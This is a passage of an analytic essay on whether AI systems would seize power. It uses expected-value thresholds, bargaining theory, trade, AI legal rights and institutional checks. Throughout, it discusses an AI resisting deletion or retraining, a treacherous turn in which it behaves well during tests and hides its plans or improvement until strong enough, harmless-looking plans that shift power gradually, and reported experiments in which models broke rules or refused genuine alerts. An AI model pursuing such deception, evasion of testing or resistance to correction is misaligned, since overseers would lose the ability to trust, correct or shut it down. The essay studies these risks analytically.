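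Carlsmith doesn't give a formula, and he doesn't assume that an AI strictly maximises expected value. A formula still makes the structure easier to see. Let S be the value of success, F the value of failure, c the cost of the path, N the value of the best peaceful option and p the chance of success. The AI tries to seize power if

pS + (1 − p)F − c > N

Moving the terms without p to the right gives p(S − F) > N − F + c. As long as the AI prefers success to failure, it tries if

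p > (N − F + c) / (S − F)

If S is 100, F is 0, c is 5 and N is 60, the threshold is 65/100, or 0.65. The employee, with these values and an even chance, would keep her job. She would steal only if the job were worth less than 45 to her. (The formula charges the cost of the path whether or not the attempt succeeds. If the AI bore that cost only when it succeeded, the threshold would be 60/95, or about 0.63.)

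When c is zero, the threshold is just how far the peaceful option lies along the line from failure to success. Changing one number at a time shows how much each matters:

| Case | S | F | c | N | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 5 | 60 | More than 65% |
| Failure is much worse | 100 | −100 | 5 | 60 | More than 82.5% |
| Stronger inhibitions | 100 | 0 | 35 | 60 | More than 95% |
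| Excellent peaceful option | 100 | 0 | 5 | 99 | No chance is high enough |
| Poor peaceful option | 100 | 0 | 5 | 10 | More than 15% |
| Enormous ambition | 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 60 | More than 6.5% |

The last two rows are the worrying ones. An AI that expects its developers to delete it soon has little to lose, so it might try to seize power even at poor odds. An AI that values vast resources in proportion to their amount might also try, because whatever it has without seizing power looks tiny next to what it could win. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI of this kind with a 50% chance of taking over. It would refuse any offer of less than half the universe's resources. If its satisfaction instead grew with the square root of its share, it would accept just over a quarter.

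People can affect both sides of the comparison. Carlsmith calls shaping what an AI wants "motivation control" and shaping what it can do "option control", and he thinks researchers too often discuss only the extreme forms of each. Societies use both against crime. Parents teach children that stealing is wrong, which raises c, and shopkeepers fit locks, which lower p. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* calls raising N "rewarding cooperation".

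### How the odds affect the motive

Shulman pointed out that lowering an AI's chance of success makes people safer in two ways. The AI is less likely to win if it tries, and it has less reason to try. In the starting case, reducing p from 90% to 60% makes an attempt a third less likely to succeed, and it also leads the AI not to make one.

Tarsney leaves open how often an agent with random goals would seek power when its chances are limited and failure is costly, because the answer depends on how one assigns probabilities to the agent's possible values. A crude assumption is that c is zero and N is equally likely to fall anywhere between F and S. An AI with a 90% chance of success would then try 90% of the time, so the overall chance of a successful takeover would be 81%. With a 45% chance of success, it would try 45% of the time, and the overall chance would be about 20%. Halving the AI's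 chance of success would therefore cut the overall chance of a takeover to a quarter. No evidence supports this assumption, but under many others the overall chance also falls faster than the AI's chance of success.

People's fear can push the other way by making peace worth less to the AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a steady reward until people shut it down. Suppose it earns one unit at each step, values a reward one step later at 99% as much, and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step. Cooperation is then worth about 50 units. If it seizes power, it gives up one step's reward but can't be shut down afterwards, so it gets 99 units minus any other losses from the fight. It will therefore fight if those losses are below about 49 units. An impatient AI, which values the next step's reward at only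 90% as much, gets 9.2 units from cooperating and 9 from fighting, so it wouldn't fight even if it had no other losses.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the patient AI would need about a 51% chance of success to prefer takeover, even if the fight did it no harm. If nervous overseers raised the chance of shutdown to 5% per step, cooperation would be worth only about 17 units, and a 17% chance of success would be enough. Saklakov argues that if an AI would lose nothing by fighting, and people know it, peace can't last because they will try to shut it down first. His model leaves out any way for the two sides to improve the peaceful option, so it shows how a conflict could escalate better than it shows that one is likely.

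### When winning is easy

If success is certain, F drops out of the formula because the AI can't fail. If the path also subtracts nothing from the AI's payoff, the AI tries whenever S is greater than N. When the path subtracted 5 units, an AI with a peaceful option worth 99 wouldn't try at any odds. It would now seize power to gain one more unit, or even a hundredth of one.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky present it, gets much of its strength here. A very weak form of instrumental convergence is enough, because controlling the world only has to be slightly more useful to the AI than its best alternative. Nearly any goal that reaches far enough into the future might meet that condition. So the scale premise, which looked demanding earlier, becomes almost trivial to satisfy once an AI has a decisive strategic advantage.

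The argument depends heavily on the takeover being risk-free, as Bostrom's paperclip counter shows. The AI stood to gain only a rise in confidence from 99.99% to 99.999%. If a failed takeover would lead to the destruction of its paperclips, it should leave the world alone unless its plan has more than about a 99.991% chance of success (0.9999/0.99999), which means less than about one chance in 11,000 of failing. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes the point with a 1% risk of failure, which is already far too high to justify the takeover.

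Even if an AI were certain it could seize power, it might be able to do so only by killing people, which it may strongly object to. The usual reply is that a superintelligence would have so many ways to win that it could find one its inhibitions didn't cover. If it had a rule against killing, it might find a plan that didn't count as killing by its own definition, or design a successor without the rule. Carlsmith isn't sure this would be so easy. If developers could reliably make an AI averse to lying, manipulation, hacking and anything else the people present would disapprove of, it would be averse to most of the other ways to win too. But an AI that runs a company can't be averse to every kind of power, so developers would need to choose correctly which kinds it avoids.

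Even an AI that could easily take over would need to prefer the result to its best peaceful option. You might like to be given a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but you probably wouldn't want to conquer it if that meant destroying it with nuclear weapons. A takeover might also interrupt things the AI values in the peaceful option. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and also wants to make one paperclip. A month-long campaign to conquer the world would make them slightly more certain of getting the paperclip, but they would miss the week with their family. A defender of the catastrophe argument can reply that a strong enough AI could take the kingdom intact and bring its family along. That may be right, but each such reply assumes a more capable AI, so the argument depends more on the capability premise.

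Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Carlsmith's earlier essay, objected that a takeover can be easy without being rational. If the attempt would lose the AI 2 units and winning would gain it only 1 unit more than a lawful compromise, the AI shouldn't try, even if it is certain to win. He added that the gain over compromise may shrink as takeovers get easier. Another commenter thought that Carlsmith's assumption of a very easy takeover already covered such losses. In the formula, the disagreement is about whether "easy" means a high p or a low c. The classic argument needs both, and c has to be smaller than the difference between S and N, which could be very small.

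### Mistakes, rules and patience

The p in the formula is the AI's own estimate of its chance of success. Carlsmith's earlier essay assumes that this estimate is reasonably accurate, but an AI can't rehearse a takeover without alerting people. If its real chance is 30% and it believes the chance is 70%, it will try in the starting case and will probably fail. The attempt could still do enormous damage, though if people survived and kept control, they would have learned something. An AI that underestimates its chance might stay peaceful when it could have succeeded.

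Errors become more dangerous when many AIs are making the same decision. Suppose 100 separately developed AIs each have a 50% chance of successfully seizing power, and each thinks it worth trying only if it estimates that chance at 65% or more. If their estimates follow a bell curve around the true figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about seven will overestimate their chances enough to think it worth trying. Copies of a single model are less likely to differ in this way, but they might all make the same mistake at once.

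The formula also treats an AI's scruples as something a large enough gain can outweigh. Some scruples work like that, but a person who refuses to torture anyone doesn't usually have a threshold in mind at which they would start. A refusal of this kind rules out the plan whatever the values of S and p. Carlsmith uses "inhibition" for rules as well as for aversions that can be outweighed, and he distinguishes inhibitions that an AI endorses from ones it would remove if it could, as a person might want to be rid of a phobia. The difference matters if the AI can modify itself. He also allows that an AI could be attracted to the path, in which case c would be negative.

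If S were 10,000 in the starting case, the threshold for seizing power would be a 0.65% chance of success. People with grand ambitions rarely reason this way, and rules are one reason to doubt that AIs will act on tiny chances of enormous gains. Carlsmith thinks ordinary training could easily leave an AI uninterested in a 1% chance of ruling the world that required a lot of lying, stealing and murder, even if taking it would serve one of the AI's long-term goals.

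A patient AI raises a different problem, because its peaceful option can include a later attack, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. In the starting case, an AI with a 40% chance of success would get 35 units on average by attacking now and 60 from lasting peace. Suppose it expects its chance to rise to 90% next year, when an attack would be worth 85, but sees a 10% risk that its developers will replace it first, which would be worth nothing to it. Waiting to attack is then worth 76.5, more than lasting peace, so the AI's good behaviour during that year is no evidence that it is satisfied.

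An AI might not need to attack. One commenter on the earlier essay expected that an AI under pressure to look peaceful would choose plans that looked harmless but gradually shifted the balance of power in its favour. Such plans fall between an open takeover and a sincere agreement, and an AI could prefer them to both.

### Several AIs choosing at once

When there are several AIs, each one's chance of seizing power depends on what the others do, and they may have to share control. Suppose that two AIs with different goals each value control of the world at 100, or 50 if they split it. Failure is worth 0, and making an attempt subtracts 5 whether or not it succeeds. Each has a 20% chance of success alone, and together they have a 90% chance. The expected value of an attempt is then 15 for an AI acting alone and 40 for each AI if they act together.

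If peace is worth 60, neither will join a rebellion, even one that is certain to succeed, because half the world minus the losses from rebelling is only 45. If peace is worth 30, each will rebel only if it expects the other to. It is stable for both to stay peaceful and also for both to rebel, and the formula doesn't determine which will happen.

One AI's attempt to seize power can also change the comparison for other AIs. Carlsmith suggests that they might join because they hope to share the gains, or because they expect people to tighten control over every AI if the first attempt fails. Suppose the second AI in the example comes to expect tighter control, and the value of its peaceful option falls from 30 to 10. It would then rebel even if it had to act alone. A war or natural disaster could also change the odds for many AIs at once, even if they had not coordinated.

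Carlsmith thinks that anyone who predicts a joint takeover should explain why the AIs would team up with one another instead of with people. He compares it to asking why a large group of strangers doesn't get together to steal everything Bob owns. Ethics and the law are part of the answer, but the strangers would also have to organise themselves, each would get only a small share, and there is no particular reason to choose Bob. The comparison may be too comforting, since humanity stands out more than Bob does because people own most of what the AIs might want and can switch the AIs off.

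## Trade, bargains and legal rights as alternatives to conflict

An AI that wants things people own could try to buy them. The no-better-deal premise is false if buying, or some other peaceful arrangement, serves the AI at least as well as taking power. The best-known reason to think trade might do so is comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo set out in the early nineteenth century. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

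Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 machines or 100 units of food, while a person can make 1 machine or 2 units of food. The AI gives up one machine for every unit of food it produces, and the person gives up only half a machine. If they trade at 0.75 machines per unit of food, the person can spend an hour growing 2 units and trade them for 1.5 machines, half a machine more than they could have made in that time. The AI gives 1.5 machines for food it would have given up 2 machines to produce, so it also gains half a machine.

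If the AI became ten times better at both jobs, it would still gain half a machine an hour from this trade. But an hour of its time would be worth 1,000 machines instead of 100, so the trade would matter much less to it.

### When taking beats trading

The person needs land to grow the food. Suppose the AI could cover that land with solar panels and use the power to make 3 more machines an hour. If it seized the land, it would lose the half a machine an hour it was gaining from trade, so it would end up 2.5 machines an hour ahead.

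It could also rent the land for 2 machines an hour, which is more than the person earned by farming. Both would then be better off. But the AI would keep only 1 of the 3 extra machines, so it would gain more by seizing the land if it could do so safely. Comparative advantage is a reason to prefer trade to having no dealings at all, and a strong AI also has the option of seizure.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* likewise concludes that an AI will trade with people who already have some protection, but that the prospect of trade does not add any. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces the problem to Ricardo's assumption that England and Portugal, which exchange cloth and wine in his model, each own themselves and can go back to making both goods if they dislike the terms. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want an efficient division of labour,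 but what happened to the Portuguese would depend on his preferences.

Horses are the usual example of how comparative advantage can fail to ensure survival. They presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after engines arrived, but their numbers collapsed anyway. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts Ricardo's arithmetic but points out that it assumes everyone's labour goes on existing. Feeding a horse can cost more than its work is worth. Europeans in the Americas took the inhabitants' land instead of leaving it to them for the sake of trade, because the land could be worth more than the trade.

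Yudkowsky argues against the view that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines AIs surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap to light the Earth would reduce their energy by about one part in 2.2 billion. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would also have to want to give it. Selling him a biscuit wouldn't get you the money either, even if he valued it at more than $77, because he can buy biscuits more cheaply elsewhere.

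That fraction is so small that it also supports the other side. If taking the Earth's sunlight carried even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything, an AI would do better to leave it alone. A very slight fondness for people would also be enough to make an AI leave it alone. The AIs Yudkowsky describes have neither this risk nor this fondness. However, an AI that has not yet left the Earth would come into conflict with people over land and power stations long before it wanted their sunlight.

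*Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, makes the broader claim that "humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". That alone wouldn't rule out trade, since the AI in the farming example was more efficient than the person at everything. The claim matters if an AI could get more of what it wants by putting the land, food and energy that keep a person alive to another use. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a new superintelligence to hire people at first, giving each of them a small task that arouses no suspicion, until it has its own factories and supply chains. Both sides would gain from each job, but the AI would need people less after each one.

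Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, is more optimistic. He argued in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialise, trade with AIs and become more productive. Many readers asked him about horses, so he wrote a reply, *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025). He considers his case plausible and supported by history, but admits that it is not a mathematical deduction. It also relies partly on people owning the AIs and spending the proceeds on things that other people make. That assumption is reasonable in a debate about wages, but a takeover would end the ownership.

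*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that even if nobody seizes anything, a job may not pay enough to live on. A person who earns 1.5 machines an hour but needs food and energy worth 2 machines would starve despite having a job. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* replies to the economics writer Noah Smith, who is also hopeful about jobs, and notes that he makes an exception for cases where people and AIs compete for something scarce, such as energy. Land poses the same problem in the farming example. Trade is most reliable as a reason for peace when the AI can't easily use the resources people need to survive.

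### Why fight when both sides could settle?

The farming example left out the damage a fight would do. War destroys things that both sides want, so in principle there should be an agreement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments would ever fail to reach one.

Suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 100 units. The AI has a 60% chance of winning them all in a war, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. The AI then expects 60 − 10 = 50 units from war, and people expect 40 − 10 = 30. If the two sides agree that the AI gets between 50 and 70 units and people get the rest, neither can expect to do better by fighting. The range is 20 units wide because the war would destroy 20 units in total.

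This range exists however strong the AI is, as long as fighting would cause losses for at least one side. But the terms depend on the balance of power. If the AI were certain to win and would lose only 1 unit by fighting, it would demand at least 99 of the 100 units. A settlement that leaves people 1 unit or less might be hard to tell apart from a takeover.

Fearon's answer was that rational parties might still fight for three reasons.

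- Private information. Suppose people think the AI has a 20% chance of winning, and the AI knows that it has an 80% chance because it has found a weakness in their computer systems. It won't accept less than 70 units, and they won't offer more than 30. The AI could prove its strength by revealing the weakness, but then people would repair it.
- Indivisible stakes. There may be no way to split what the two sides want. Whether a particular AI goes on existing might look like such a case, though people could save a copy of the AI and promise to restart it later, or compensate it in some other way.
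- Commitment problems. Both sides may prefer an agreement to war, but one of them will have a reason to break it later, and the other knows this.

All of this assumes that the two sides can communicate. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, warn that we might be no more able to negotiate with a superintelligence than chimpanzees are with us. But AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* argues that people fail to trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate, rather than because ants have nothing to offer, and an AI could communicate with us. Even with ants, an offer as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" would achieve a lot, and understanding it takes little intelligence. This is a good reply to the claim that a gap in intelligence makes bargaining impossible, but it doesn't show that the terms would be good for us.

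### An AI whose power is growing

The commitment problem is the most serious of the three for AI, because the balance of power may change quickly. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance next year, with the same 100 units at stake and the same losses from fighting. If people fight now, they expect 70 − 10 = 60 units. If they wait, the AI will be able to demand at least 80, leaving them 20 at most.

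The AI could promise never to demand more than 40 units. This would leave people with 60, as much as they expect from fighting, and would give the AI twice the 20 units it expects from a war this year. But next year nothing would stop it from demanding 80. People who foresee this will want to shut it down now, even though that wastes 20 units. The AI could avoid this by hiding how fast it is improving, so the commitment problem makes the information problem worse.

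An AI can also be the side running out of time. If it expects its developers to replace it next year, it expects never to be able to do more than it can now. Their promise to treat it well afterwards is worth little if they can delete it.

### Legal rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that existing law makes that promise even harder to keep. An AI system is the property of the company that made it, so the company may delete or retrain it at will. The company will often want to, because an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40% is worth much less to it than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. If the AI resists, the government will probably take the company's side, so the AI has a reason to treat everyone who might intervene as an opponent. Replacing the AI therefore benefits the company but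 puts everyone in danger.

They model this as a game in which people and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. Attacks by people include shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. Attacks by the AI include anything that stops people from pursuing their goals.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore the AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

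If the AI is peaceful, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Whatever the AI does, people do better by attacking, and the same is true for the AI. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends only on the order of the payoffs. If an unprovoked attack did enough damage to leave the attacker with only 2,500, each side would leave a peaceful opponent alone. The game therefore assumes that a successful surprise attack is better for the attacker than peace, which is close to the no-better-deal premise. Salib and Goldstein restrict the model to AIs of "moderate power", which have some chance of escaping human control but would take a real risk by trying. People can switch off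 a weaker system, and an AI strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from us and risk nothing by attacking.

They reject punishing AIs for bad behaviour because it won't deter an AI that already expects deletion. They also reject giving AIs a right not to be shut down. People can't credibly promise to keep honouring it as AIs become more capable, and it helps one side only by taking something from the other, so it may not be enough to make peace worthwhile for both. *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument, adds that a slight change in the balance of power could end this kind of peace.

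Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Corporations, which are also powerful non-human agents with their own goals, already have these rights. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But people and AIs could make billions of small contracts that a court could enforce. For example, people might provide computing power in return for a cancer cure. Each exchange would leave both sides better off, and an attack would prevent all later ones.

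Peace is better than a surprise attack only if trade adds more than 2,000 units to each side's 3,000. If trade adds 150 units a year indefinitely, and each side values next year's gains at 95% of this year's, trade is worth 3,000 units. Peace is then worth 6,000, more than the 5,000 from an attack. But if the AI valued next year's gains at only 80% of this year's, trade would be worth 750 units to it, and it would still attack.

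Even when both sides are patient, mutual attack remains stable, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. So trade gives both sides a reason to want peace, but each must still trust the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help by serving as a Schelling point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it too.

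### Objections to AI rights

The AI's power might not stay moderate. Suppose everyone expects the AI to be able to overpower humanity in ten years. Ten years of trade are worth only about 1,200 units in the last example, so people would do better to attack immediately. The AI would then expect an attack, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Salib and Goldstein reply that even a superintelligence might want to trade with people for a long time, because its own labour would be too valuable to use on lesser tasks. This argument holds if supporting people continues to take few resources, but it has the same weakness as the farming example.

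Property can also make an AI more powerful, because it can use money to rent computers, buy robots and hire people. Salib and Goldstein think the incentives to keep trading reduce this danger. They add that fines and other penalties could start to deter an AI that has property to lose. That argument is strongest while the AI is weak enough for a court to collect the fine. If the AI uses its wealth to become too powerful to punish, penalties will no longer give it a reason to obey the law.

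The rights might also protect an AI from correction. In the game, retraining a faulty system counts as an attack, but developers need to be able to retrain a system if they have given it the wrong goals. An AI that willingly accepts retraining would gain little from these rights, and people would lose some control over one that doesn't. Salib and Goldstein can answer that people will lose this control anyway once AIs are strong enough to resist, so it is better to have a working system of trade in place beforehand. How convincing this is depends on how soon people expect developers to learn to control what AIs want.

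*The case for AI property rights* draws on the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish money and private property, from which Lenin had to retreat within a few years. But Soviet farmers could grow less when the state took their grain, whereas today's AI systems work without owning anything. Property may be a good way to give an AI a stake in peace, but there is little sign so far that AIs need it to be productive.

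### Bargaining with an AI that nobody can punish

Salib and Goldstein leave aside AIs that could easily defeat us. The economist Henry Thompson thinks that even these might have reasons to hold back. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), he imagines a superintelligence that doesn't care about people at all but wants the zinc they mine. The AI will buy the zinc if a government can punish theft severely enough and it is worth the government's while to do so. Otherwise the AI will take the zinc without paying.

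But it might not take everything. Suppose the AI can seize 100 units of zinc this year, after which people will see little point in mining and it will get only 10 units a year. Or it can tax them 40 units every year and leave them enough to make mining worthwhile. The tax is better for the AI if

δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40

where δ is how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's. So it will choose the tax if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. He concludes that it would behave like a rational autocrat, who protects his subjects because he lives off what they produce.

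In Thompson's scenario, the AI taxes people instead of trading with them, because taxing is always better for it. The scenario challenges the idea that a takeover must end in extinction, but it isn't a counterexample to the no-better-deal premise, because the AI has already taken power. Thompson says the same reasoning covers slavery, in which the AI might feed, educate and care for people because healthy slaves produce more.

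An AI's patience protects people only while it has no better use for the resources that keep them alive. Suppose it could replace the miners with machines that produced 60 units a year, at a one-time cost of 300 units. The machines would bring in 20 units a year more than the tax and pay for themselves in fifteen years. An impatient AI might not make the switch, but one that expects to run for millions of years would. Thompson argues that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't flee to a rival AI that takes less, and the AI is impatient. These conditions leave out a patient AI that can do without human workers, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

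In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by mining only what they need. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it might pay people in advance to mine more. If the zinc it bought would be worth 50 units to it and it could get 40 by leaving people alone, it would pay as long as it valued zinc delivered later at least 80% as much as zinc delivered now.

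This is a clever way for weak people to bargain, but they have to act together, because anyone who mines a surplus gives the AI something to steal. It also works only if the AI can't force them to work. Thompson similarly suggests that people could pay an AI to be more careful if it wants nothing they own but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. They would need something to pay with, though, and that is hardest to find when the AI wants nothing from people.

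### Promises an AI could be held to

Arrangements like these last only as long as they serve the AI. The pi calculator would destroy people as soon as it expected this to yield more decimals, so Bostrom concluded that relying on instrumental reasons to keep an AI safe is dangerous if the AI may later become extremely powerful.

Bostrom suggested that an AI could make its promises credible by adopting keeping its word as a final goal and letting others verify this. He thought that agents able to change their own goals openly could use this ability to enforce agreements with one another.

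For the AI whose chance of winning was about to rise from 30% to 90%, the value of a binding promise depends on whether people have noticed the danger. If they are about to attack, the AI expects 20 units from a war and could get up to 40 by binding itself to a permanent settlement, so it should bind itself. If they haven't noticed, it can wait a year and demand 80. An AI therefore has more reason to make a binding promise when people are alert and still strong enough to act than when they have become complacent.

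People would also have to verify the AI's promise. Developers can't yet reliably read a system's goals, and an AI that planned to break its promise would have good reason to make the same promise as one that planned to keep it. If developers could read all of an AI's goals, they might not need a bargain, because they could look for dangerous goals directly. But checking a single commitment might be easier than checking everything the AI wants, and a method that could only check commitments would still be very useful.

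Developers could offer a more modest deal to an AI that is still weak. They might promise it computing power later if it admits now that its goals differ from theirs, or if it reports a weakness in their security instead of exploiting it. A weak AI may accept little. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, an AI with a 2% chance of taking over should accept slightly more than 2% of what it would win. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, as in Forethought's example of a risk-averse AI, about 0.04% would be enough. The share needed rises with the AI's chance of success, so developers would give up least by making an offer before the AI looks dangerous.

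The AI would also have to believe the offer. Developers often test models with invented scenarios, so an AI might suspect that a promise of payment was another test, or expect that admitting to bad goals would lead to retraining rather than a reward. In the system-administrator experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 refused most of the genuine security alerts it received because it suspected a trick, and an AI could be just as suspicious of a genuine offer. Developers could build a reputation by keeping small promises to earlier models, including promises that no longer benefit them. But an AI would still have to trust them to pay after it had given up its only advantage, and at present it would have no legal way to make them.

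## Law, public institutions and developers' oversight as checks

A billionaire who wants a farmer's land could hire enough armed men to take it, but will almost always offer to buy it instead, because courts and police protect the farmer and most of the billionaire's own staff would refuse to help. The checks premise is that nothing of this kind would stop an AI in time. A check can deter an AI from trying or defeat an attempt already under way, and the checks that restrain a billionaire might do neither.

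### What restrains powerful people and companies

Property law works partly by making stolen things less useful. Someone who seizes a farm can't easily sell it or borrow against it, because buyers and banks check who owns it. An AI that needed to sell what it took would face the same obstacle, but one that wanted only electricity and computer time could use them without anyone recognizing its ownership. Property law also doesn't prevent an AI, or a company that an AI runs, from lawfully buying far more than anyone expected.

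Liability makes whoever causes damage pay for it. Suppose a thief gains $1,000, has a one-in-five chance of going to court, and would then owe $10,000. On average the theft leaves the thief $1,000 worse off. An AI that owns nothing can't pay, so the same theft would leave it $1,000 ahead.

The threat of liability can still influence the AI's developer. If $2 million of monitoring would prevent a 10% chance of $50 million in damage, a developer who would have to pay for the damage saves $3 million on average by buying it. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, the average damage is $1 trillion, but the company loses only $10 billion on average. Liability is therefore the weakest deterrent for the largest disasters. Penalties for near misses would work better, because the company would still be around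 to pay them.

Police and armies can usually stop a person because a person is in one place and has no backup copy. They could also seize a data centre, since it is hard to hide a building that uses as much power as a town. This gives governments strong control over any AI that needs many chips. They have less control if the AI can run on ordinary computers scattered across many countries, because every government involved would have to cooperate. They also have less control if the AI can do its damage before officials agree on a response.

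Auditors check a company's accounts against records that the company doesn't control, such as its bank's. An AI's auditor would need the same independence, but the AI may have written the records itself. The records may also be too long for people to read without help from another AI.

Even a dictator depends on other people's consent. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Automation would weaken this check on an AI by replacing people who might refuse orders.

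These checks all depend on someone noticing a problem in time, or on the AI expecting that someone will. An AI that behaved perfectly until nobody could punish it would escape them all.

### Testing, and an AI that waits

Testing would also fail to catch Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to strike. He thought that behaving well in a closed test environment is "a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike", because good behaviour gets an AI released.

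A treacherous turn can follow years of honest behaviour. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years the best way to do this is to give good answers and earn money, so the AI passes every test honestly. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If it isn't yet strong enough to get away with this, it hides the idea. Bostrom also suggests that an AI might deliberately malfunction in some reassuring way. Its engineers would think they had learned something and put more trust in the next system, which might have the same goal.

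Most checks on people rely on past behaviour. Banks ask whether a borrower repaid earlier loans, and parole boards ask how a prisoner behaved in custody. If Bostrom is right, this kind of evidence is worthless for judging a sufficiently intelligent AI, and Danaher thought that was a lot to give up. He suspected that Bostrom, who is used to reasoning with probabilities, would lower his estimate of the danger if an AI had behaved well for long enough, but Danaher found no such qualification in the chapter.

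A clean test record is stronger evidence that an AI is safe if a dangerous AI would often give itself away. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that an AI is dangerous, and that a dangerous AI would give itself away in one test out of twenty. If the AI passes 100 independent tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls below one in a thousand. If a dangerous AI would never give itself away, the chance stays at 10%.

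People testing an AI don't know whether it is safe, dangerous but careless, or dangerous and able to deceive them perfectly. If they give the careless AI and the perfect deceiver a 5% chance each, a hundred clean tests almost rule out the careless one, but the chance of a perfect deceiver stays at about 5%, and more tests of the same kind would hardly change it. Good behaviour is therefore evidence of safety only up to a point. After that, people need evidence the AI can't fake, such as a reliable way to read its goals from its internal workings.

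One online critic of Bostrom's book argues that today's language models don't fit his story, because they are general-purpose AIs that do what people want without any plan to strike later. Good behaviour can't prove that the models have no such plan. The experiments on shutdown and office work slightly support the critic's claim, because models broke rules openly and for small gains, which is not how a patient strategist would act.

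### Correction after a warning

Many short versions of the catastrophe argument have no step about whether people could correct the AI. Bostrom's 2014 version hardly needs one because his AI already has a decisive strategic advantage. Müller and Cannon's reconstruction includes the loss of human control in its first premise. Tarsney leaves this step implicit in the broader claim that a superhuman AI that values power would endanger humanity.

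*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith first made public in 2021, devotes a chapter to correction. In his fourth premise, AI systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. In his fifth, this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone. The earlier damage would be an enormous warning, and people would have a chance to act on it. Carlsmith gave the fifth premise a 40% chance if the first four were true, so he thought people would probably keep control even then.

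The main reason for doubt is that an AI could work against the clean-up. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to remove and contain, but it isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would be trying to spread, and might be better at that than people are at containing it.

People might also fix the wrong thing. If developers penalise an AI every time they catch it misbehaving, it may learn either to behave or to hide what it does, and they will see the same improvement either way. The fix might also come too late. At the UK AI Security Institute's estimated rate of progress, if a problem took six months to understand and fix, AI systems would by then be handling tasks 2.7 times as long, and the fix might not work on them.

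Aviation shows how correction can work, and that one warning may not be enough. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed and killed 189 people, but airlines kept flying the model. After a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded it until Boeing changed the design. Investigators had wreckage to examine and legal powers to demand evidence. Boeing couldn't hide the crashes, but an AI's misconduct may leave no visible damage.

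### The case for relying on ordinary institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that things would get that far. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because companies, habits and laws had to change too. They think an AI's abilities matter less than the power people choose to give it. People can limit that power with methods they already use for other risky technology, such as giving a system access only to what it needs, monitoring it, and installing the equivalent of circuit breakers.

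They also think an AI would have to prove itself in small jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at the small jobs. This is a good reply to stories in which an AI is clever enough to conquer the world but can't understand a request. It doesn't deal with an AI that deceives perfectly, which would do the small jobs well. However, strict limits on access would leave even that AI able to do very little harm, whatever it was planning.

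In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about whether future machines obey the law than about whether they share human values. He noted that people already live peacefully among strangers whose values they would dislike. Hanson has often compared humans in an economy run by machines to today's retirees, who couldn't defend their savings by force. Younger people rarely rob them, because the law that protects those savings also protects everyone else's property.

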